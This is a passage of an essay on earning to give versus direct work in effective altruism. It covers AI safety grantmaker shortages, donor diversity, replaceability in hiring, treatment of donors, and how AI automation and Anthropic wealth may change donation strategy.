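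Anthropic's staff are also hard to place in the old debate. About 5,300 of them reportedly hold $232 billion in shares (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though the shares must be very unequally distributed. A safety researcher who joined in 2022 because of the work and now gives away half of a fortune has done direct work and has also donated more than almost anyone who ever earned to give. Yet she doesn't meet the usual definition of earning to give if she didn't choose the job for the pay. A colleague who joined to get rich and donate does meet it, at least if the job does no harm, and some people in the movement think that building frontier AI does a great deal of harm. Many of the largest donors of the next few years will therefore be people who never had to choose between earning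 to give and direct work.

Trevor Levin, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had already argued in December 2024 that people who work in AI should donate as well. His *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* points to work that large funders cannot or will not support.

### How both shortages can exist at once

Before money can become grants, somebody has to find each project, judge it and decide how much it should get. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (March 2026), Julian Hazell, also of Coefficient Giving, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world do this for AI safety. When Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in size, its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and the team judged that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, good projects had been going unfunded because there were too few people to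 assess them.

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, made the case more bluntly in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving often hired fewer people than it had planned, and it had just extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

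The post was a job advertisement, and readers pushed back. One, who had helped SFF choose grants, named five organisations, including METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser gave several possible reasons why Coefficient Giving, if it had so much money, had not fully funded them. A group may be looking for other funders to avoid depending on one. It may be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard for grants. It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for a review.

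Another reader divided an estimated 1,400 people working on AI safety by 50 grantmakers and thought the result, 28 each, did not seem overwhelming. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio left out people who could work in the field if they were funded. Grantmakers now spend much of their time identifying organisations the field lacks and finding people to found them, which takes far longer than approving an application. Part of the criticism still holds, because Coefficient Giving chose this slower kind of grantmaking in the expectation of better results and could spend faster if it accepted worse ones.

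Similar reasoning supports a high bar for grants. In the comments on his 2023 post, Wentworth predicted that if a government put $100 billion into alignment, a great many projects would be about alignment only in name. In medicine, clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment has no comparable test, so weak researchers could come to dominate the field and set its standards. Another commenter replied that the field was then smaller than linguistics and far from that danger. Even so, a funder who half believes Wentworth will leave money unspent rather than pay for work it cannot judge.

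The shortage of people is mostly a shortage of experienced people. Training fellowships expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The graduates need supervision, but senior researchers and research managers are scarce, so employers look for the few juniors who can work alone. Employers can also get hundreds of applicants for an operations job and still find none who both knows the field and has run a growing organisation.

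Some work is short of money for legal reasons. American foundations such as Good Ventures cannot give to political campaigns, and the law tightly limits their support for lobbying. Research charities face no such limits, so they can have plenty of money while advocacy groups with similar aims struggle to pay staff. Individuals can fund both. Anthropic's $40 million shows that political money for AI safeguards exists, but it comes from a company that those safeguards would regulate, and some advocates fear that its staff's donations will favour technical research over campaigns against the industry.

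### What an 80% rejection rate can show

In April 2026 a 19-year-old student asked on the Forum whether to spend four more years training as a dentist and then donate to work on s-risks, the danger that AI causes suffering on an enormous scale. The student had read that donors don't know where to spend their money, but also that 80% of people who want to work on AI risk can't get hired or funded. The student asked why donors don't lower the bar and fund average projects too.

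The 80% figure has no source. The student guessed that 10–20% of aspiring researchers find a place and added that this might be wrong. It is also unclear whether the figure should count rejected applications or rejected people, and the two rates differ greatly. If ten programmes each accept 3% of applicants and decide independently, someone who applies to all ten has about a 26% chance of getting into at least one. The real share of people who get in would be lower, because the same strong candidates tend to win several places.

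A former METR employee replied that a rejection rate of 80% would make AI safety jobs about a tenth as selective as jobs at Walmart. He had once offered to fly out for an interview anyone who did well on one of METR's tests, whatever their work history, and nobody had accepted. A critic pointed out that he had posted the offer on a Twitter account with 418 followers, so the lack of takers is weak evidence of how many capable people there are.

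Even if the 80% figure were accurate, it would not answer the student's question. Suppose that 100 people each ask for $100,000. In one field, 20 of them are good enough and the funder has $3 million, so it funds the 20, rejects 80 and keeps $1 million. In another field, 50 are good enough but the funder has only $2 million, so it also funds 20 and rejects 80. A $1 million donation would fund ten more good researchers in the second field, but none in the first that year.

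The student objected that rejected people do no research, so funding even a mediocre project would be better than leaving the money unspent. That would be true if projects used only money. But if each extra junior researcher takes a fifth of a senior researcher's time, the ten whom the first funder could still afford would take up all the time of two senior researchers, who might have produced more on their own. Some projects would also do harm, and money saved now can pay for better ones later. As another reply noted, a funder may also reject a good applicant because it can't tell that the applicant is good.

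So it would help the would-be dentist to know how many good s-risk projects went unfunded for lack of money, but the rejection rate doesn't show this. Even a clear figure would describe 2026, and the first donations from a dental practice would come after 2030.

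## Why encourage and respect donors, and how strong are the objections?

A field with plenty of money can still depend on the judgement of the one or two people who control that money. Abraham Rowe, a charity founder, made this his main argument for donors in *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* (2023). Other defenders of earning to give cite the many applicants for EA jobs, the donors the community might lose, and how quickly an individual can give.

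### One large donor or a hundred smaller ones

Rowe imagines a new charity that needs $1 million. It could get $850,000 from one donor and the rest from smaller ones, $25 from each of 40,000 people, or $10,000 from each of 100. Hardly any charity can find 40,000 donors, and most EA organisations have to rely on a single large one. If that donor leaves, the charity loses 85% of its income and may close. A charity with 100 equal donors loses only 5% if five leave, and if fifty leave, it can probably learn something about its work from their decision.

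Rowe's first organisation, Utility Farm, had about 50 supporters, none of whom dominated its budget. He later worked for a group with about 100 times the revenue but roughly the same number of donors giving over $1,000, and found it more precarious. He also thought that more donors would spread power and bring spending closer to what the community as a whole cares about. If 5,000 more people each gave $20,000 a year, annual donations would rise by $100 million.

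Gregory Lewis, a commenter, agreed that variety is good but thought Rowe overvalued it. He argued that Utility Farm's staff would surely have swapped their budget for the larger group's, even with the worries that came with it. Lewis guessed that $800,000 from a reasonable number of people might be better than $1 million from one donor, but not better than $2 million. He also thought finding 5,000 such people would be a huge task. *Thoughts on earning to give (MCF 2024 memo)* reports that Giving What We Can recorded 823 people who gave $10,000 or more in 2023. That is enough for eight charities of the kind Rowe describes.

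Rowe replied that nobody had yet spent millions on recruiting mid-sized donors, who give roughly $1,000 to $25,000 a year to an organisation. He also suggested a more modest target, in which an organisation with a $10 million budget might get no more than 40% from any one funder and 15–20% from mid-sized donors. The mid-sized donors' share would take 150 to 200 people giving $10,000 each, or about a fifth of the 823 for one organisation.

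Having many donors doesn't by itself make them independent, though. Imma, who earns to give, tried to be the kind of donor Rowe wanted and found it hard. Her job had nothing to do with the causes she cared about, she had to do her research in her free time, and she did not trust her own judgement with so much at stake. So she gave to funds, which meant that a few grantmakers again decided where the money went. An AI safety researcher who commented on Rowe's post would hesitate to support any group that Coefficient Giving had turned down or dropped, even in the researcher's own field. If a hundred donors all think like this, they will stop funding a group when the large funder does.

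Rowe proposed having perhaps five times as many funds, run by people with different views, so that donors could delegate without all delegating to the same place. Imma suggested that funds publish more about their grants, so that donors could follow up on the good ones. She also liked funding circles, in which donors assess projects together, but most she knew of required a large budget. Someone with experience of them added that members often defer to whichever expert is in the room.

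The new wealth from AI companies makes independent funding more valuable. A group that tests AI models for danger, or campaigns for rules the companies dislike, loses credibility if those companies fund it. More donations from AI company staff wouldn't solve this. A hundred Anthropic employees giving $10,000 each would match Rowe's arithmetic, but their wealth depends on one share price, and the group would still rely on money from the people it is meant to scrutinize. Donations from a doctor or an engineer at an unrelated company have neither problem. The number of donors matters even more in American politics, because the law limits what one person, however rich, may give a candidate for Congress to $7,000 over a primary and general election. A hundred donors can together give $700,000.

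Rowe's argument is therefore strong for groups that need independence from the AI industry or from a single grantmaker. A few hundred donors who make up their own minds would help these groups a great deal, but the argument is a weak reason to expect another 5,000 donors or to spend heavily on finding them.

### Jobs that someone else would do

Several people in the 2025 *Debate* revived Tomasik's old point about replaceability. They said that EA jobs attract many outstanding applicants, so the person who gets one often displaces somebody nearly as capable and might do more good by earning and donating.

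Whether a software engineer who could donate $40,000 a year should take a direct job instead depends on how large a yearly donation would make the employer as happy with its next candidate as with her. Rowe has guessed that this is under $10,000 for many junior posts and over $50,000 for more senior ones. In *the current limiting factor for new charities* (2024), Joey Savoie, who leads AIM, the organisation that helps people start charities, valued one more charity founder at around $1 million a year.

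| Job on offer | What she would add, per year | What she could donate instead | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior post | $10,000 | $40,000 | Donate |
| Senior post | $60,000 | $40,000 | Take the job |
| Charity founder | about $1 million | $40,000 | Found the charity |

Unlike the other two figures, Savoie's compares a founder with no founder at all, because AIM would not accept the next person on its list. He expected the value to be half as high for animal welfare and mental health, twice as high for global health, and four times as high for charities that build up EA itself. AIM started eight charities in 2023, so few people have this choice. Savoie also thought that early funding had overtaken founders as the main limit on new charities. A year later, that no longer held for animal welfare. Williamson and Farestvedt (2025) wrote in *Charity Entrepreneurship is bottlenecked by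 a lack of great animal founders* that AIM could launch four new animal charities but expected to struggle to find people to run them.

Rowe's guesses about ordinary jobs are also disputable. In one survey of EA leaders, the median gap in value between the first and second choice for a post was $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. On those figures, the engineer should take either job. But a critic noted that only seven people had answered. Another calculated that the gap was about a third of the value of the post, so an employer should be nearly as happy with its first choice working two thirds of the week as with its second choice working full time, for the same salary. Few managers would accept that trade for a junior post. Hiring tests are also noisy, and some of the apparent gap between two applicants would disappear if they were retested.

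Recruiters disagree about how close the second-best candidate comes to the best. One at the Centre for Effective Altruism, with more than six years of hiring experience, couldn't remember a round in which the top two were indistinguishable, and guessed that the best candidate might be twice as useful as the next. A manager who had filled about 20 operations posts elsewhere thought there had been a second person worth hiring in around 15 of those rounds.

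Alexander Gordon-Brown, the London trader who has given away nearly half his income, adds a rule that favours donating. A hire is worth either what it would cost to get equal talent some other way or what that talent achieves, whichever is less. Clean water is worth thousands of dollars a year to him, but he wouldn't pay $1,000 for a year's supply, because he can get it for much less. Suppose the senior employer could attract someone as good as the engineer by raising the salary by $25,000. She would then add at most $25,000, however much her work achieves, so her $40,000 donation is better. The rule no longer favours donating if an employer cannot raise pay further, perhaps because higher salaries would look bad. Gordon-Brown thought Coefficient Giving might be in that position. For employers that could still pay more, he doubted that a hire was often worth more than the low six figures.

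The result also changes if she gives to a better charity than the one that would employ her. If a dollar does twice as much good there, her $40,000 counts as $80,000 and does more good than her taking the senior job.

The main opponent in the 2025 debate was Caleb, a commenter who for a while was the only person arguing that enough people already earned to give. He didn't think the queue for EA jobs settled the matter, because many useful jobs are outside EA organisations, such as working for a member of Congress. He also argued that earning a lot of money is difficult, and that many direct workers he knew would not earn dramatically more if they left. He said that most people earning to give were not attempting careers that might let them donate more than $1 million a year, and that they learnt less about the problems they cared about and came across fewer good projects. Another participant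 doubted that most EAs could find a direct job that suited them better than donating, just as they would doubt that 85% of devout believers were suited to be clergy. Caleb replied that this might be true of jobs at EA organisations but not of useful jobs in general.

Congressional offices also have many applicants, but the runner-up there may not care about AI safety, so the gap between the hire and the runner-up may be larger than at an EA charity whose applicants all share its aims. Caleb is also right that the engineer is unusual. The median person earning to give donated only $2,000 in 2020, and even the junior post, with its gap of $10,000, does five times as much good as that. Crowded hiring is therefore a good reason for people with high pay and ordinary prospects in direct work to donate a lot. It is a much weaker reason for a modest donor to turn down a direct job offer, and it doesn't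 support the idea that donors in general do more good than workers.

### Donors who feel scorned

A community that thinks donations are useful should care whether donors keep giving. The clearest example is Gordon-Brown, who complained that coolness towards donors had weakened his motivation. In 2024 he also estimated that his yearly risk of losing interest in giving was higher than the return he could expect from shares after inflation, so he gives promptly instead of investing the money to give later.

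Small increases in that risk can greatly reduce total giving. If the engineer plans to give $40,000 a year for 20 years, with a 2% chance each year that she stops for good, she will give about $665,000 on average. If feeling unwelcome raises that chance to 7%, the average falls to about $440,000. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how much respect affects giving. But treating a donor decently takes very little effort, so even a small effect would justify it.

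Respect for donors may also keep people in the movement after employers turn them away. Gordon-Brown had seen graduates look for an "impactful" job straight after university, fail, and leave the movement. Another member thought the advice they got might be too hopeful because their advisers at EA organisations had all succeeded in getting such jobs.

An AI safety researcher who replied to *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective* described a risk of encouraging donors. The researcher had nearly chosen finance, a safe career they expected to enjoy. The vague feeling that donating was still somewhat good made it harder to see how much more valuable direct work would be, and many talented mathematicians they knew felt the same pull. If praise for donors leads even one such person to choose trading over direct work, AI safety could lose more than the donations are worth.

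That is a reason to be careful when advising people who have a real chance of doing important research, but a poor reason to be cold to a nurse or a programmer who has no such chance, or to a trader who made the choice ten years ago. The community can thank people for what they give without pretending that all paths are equally good, and can still tell a gifted researcher to do research. Praise can also do harm, as Rowe found when, after pledging to give, he began to measure his worth in the community by how much he earned.

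### Giving before the large money arrives

Rowe's own career is an example of what a small early gift can do. He started Utility Farm in 2016 while earning about $35,000 a year, and spent perhaps $300 a month on it. Then one donor gave about $500, which allowed the group to buy supplies or hire a contractor for the first time. Utility Farm later merged into Wild Animal Initiative, which the evaluator ACE named a top charity four years running. Gordon-Brown likewise thinks his best donations were early ones, either to 80,000 Hours in 2014 or to Charity Science (which grew into AIM) in 2015. Each made up more than 15% of the recipient's budget. Both men are looking back at successes, and early gifts that led nowhere are less likely to be written about.

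In mid-2026, before Anthropic's shares went on sale, someone who works on AI safety communications and policy argued that such opportunities were about to become especially valuable. Projects often wait three to six months for a large funder's decision, and large funders are better at expanding proven groups than at starting new ones. The writer wanted "unhobbled" donors, who would give quickly, accept a high risk of failure, support political work without a tax deduction, and put their names to public campaigns. The writer expected the large money to go first to organisations that already existed when it arrived, so early donors could decide which ones those were. The writer also suggested that big funders pay rebates to people who had backed their grantees early.

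But the advantage may not last. One of the political opportunities the writer had in mind, the American midterm elections, has already passed, and Anthropic staff will be able to give much more from spring 2027. Someone with savings can donate before then, but a student who starts training for a well-paid job today cannot.

A donor who helps start a charity is also betting that others will pay to keep it going. Savoie estimated that AIM spends about $150,000 getting a charity started and that the charity needs another $150,000 in seed money. After that, it may need about $300,000 a year for three more years before it is secure. Gordon-Brown also has doubts about small one-off grants to individuals, because they take the funder a lot of time to assess and give the recipient very little security.

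Speed is therefore a strong reason for people who already have money to give it soon, especially to projects they know firsthand. It has little bearing on whether anyone should start a career of earning to give.

### Should it be the default career?

Celeste, a blogger, thinks it should be, at least for people who are neither geniuses nor saints. Her example is a technology worker in London who lives on €45,000 a year. If the worker takes home €55,000, she can donate €10,000. If she becomes good enough to take home €100,000, she can donate €55,000, more than five times as much, although her pay has not quite doubled. Celeste makes an exception for AI safety, which needs very good people, a need that money alone cannot meet.

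Lydia Nottingham replied that Celeste should count what the worker gives over her whole life. Nottingham expects cheaper AI labour to replace the worker within about two to six years, so the worker might donate less than $100,000–300,000 instead of the roughly $1 million she had hoped to give. Nottingham thinks the worker would do better to acquire things that AI won't supply by default, such as good judgement and the ability to lead, or to own shares that might become very valuable. Nottingham also thinks that using an ordinary academic post for important research, or starting a useful organisation with investors' money, would be even better than taking an existing EA job. She would recommend earning to give only to people aiming for very large sums.

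Celeste found parts of this convincing, including the points about turning ordinary jobs into useful ones and about the billions expected from Anthropic. But she doubted that AI would change everything so soon, and noted that the worker could meanwhile fund other people's careers in AI safety.

Their disagreement depends mainly on how long well-paid jobs will last. At €55,000 a year, four years of donations come to €220,000 and forty years come to €2.2 million. Rapid automation would also shorten many careers in direct work, including research, so it does not count only against donors. It would also make money given now more useful than money given later. A worker who already earns well might therefore donate more under Nottingham's assumptions, while a student facing years of training has little reason to pursue a well-paid job in order to donate.

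Some people object to encouraging earning to give no matter how long the jobs last. One participant in the 2025 debate feared that it lets people justify working in finance, oil or the development of more powerful AI by promising to make up for the harm with donations, and said Bankman-Fried seemed to have reasoned this way. The usual definition of earning to give already excludes jobs that the donor believes are harmful, but a person paid $500,000 a year is not the best judge of whether their work does harm. This is a serious problem for donors who care about AI safety, because some of the best-paid jobs open to them are at companies building the systems they fear. The objection does not apply to surgeons or most programmers, so it is a poor reason to look down on donors in general, though it is a good reason to consult someone with no stake in the salary before taking a job that might be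 harmful.

### What organisations have tried

In the 2024 memo, Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can argued for having more people earning to give because they would bring in more money, make funding more varied, and could set an example that keeps the movement close to its principles. He also proposed redefining earning to give as donating at least 20% of your income, and typically more than half, to the charities you think do the most good per dollar, while working in a job that does no harm. Donors would no longer need to earn more than they otherwise would have, since some of the most promising ones simply like their well-paid jobs.

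Readers of the memo disagreed about this. One objected that a rule based on percentages can favour the person who gives less, since someone who earns $500,000 and gives 10% donates $50,000, while someone who earns $50,000 and gives 90% donates $45,000. Another wanted to keep the condition about higher pay, because earning to give is a choice about how to spend one's working time. A third, who works in finance, gave 10–20% until he had enough savings, then raised this to 50%. He now regards those early years as preparation, but any strict threshold would have excluded him then, when encouragement might have mattered most.

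Hoeijmakers also wanted one organisation to take charge of how the movement talks about earning to give, and another to build a community for donors. The second idea led to Giving What We Can's short-lived club for donors. Membership was anonymous and open to people who were earning to give, had done so before, or hoped to later. One former donor said choosing causes alone had been overwhelming, and a group doing research together would have kept them more engaged. The club closed as part of a wider cut in projects, so its closure is weak evidence of what donors wanted. Giving What We Can looked for someone else to take on the idea, and the Centre for Effective Altruism indicated that it might.

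A commenter suggested that a retreat for people earning to give could charge enough to cover its costs, or even make a profit to donate. Attendees would pay from their leisure budgets, and the retreat could continue even if EA organisations changed their priorities again.
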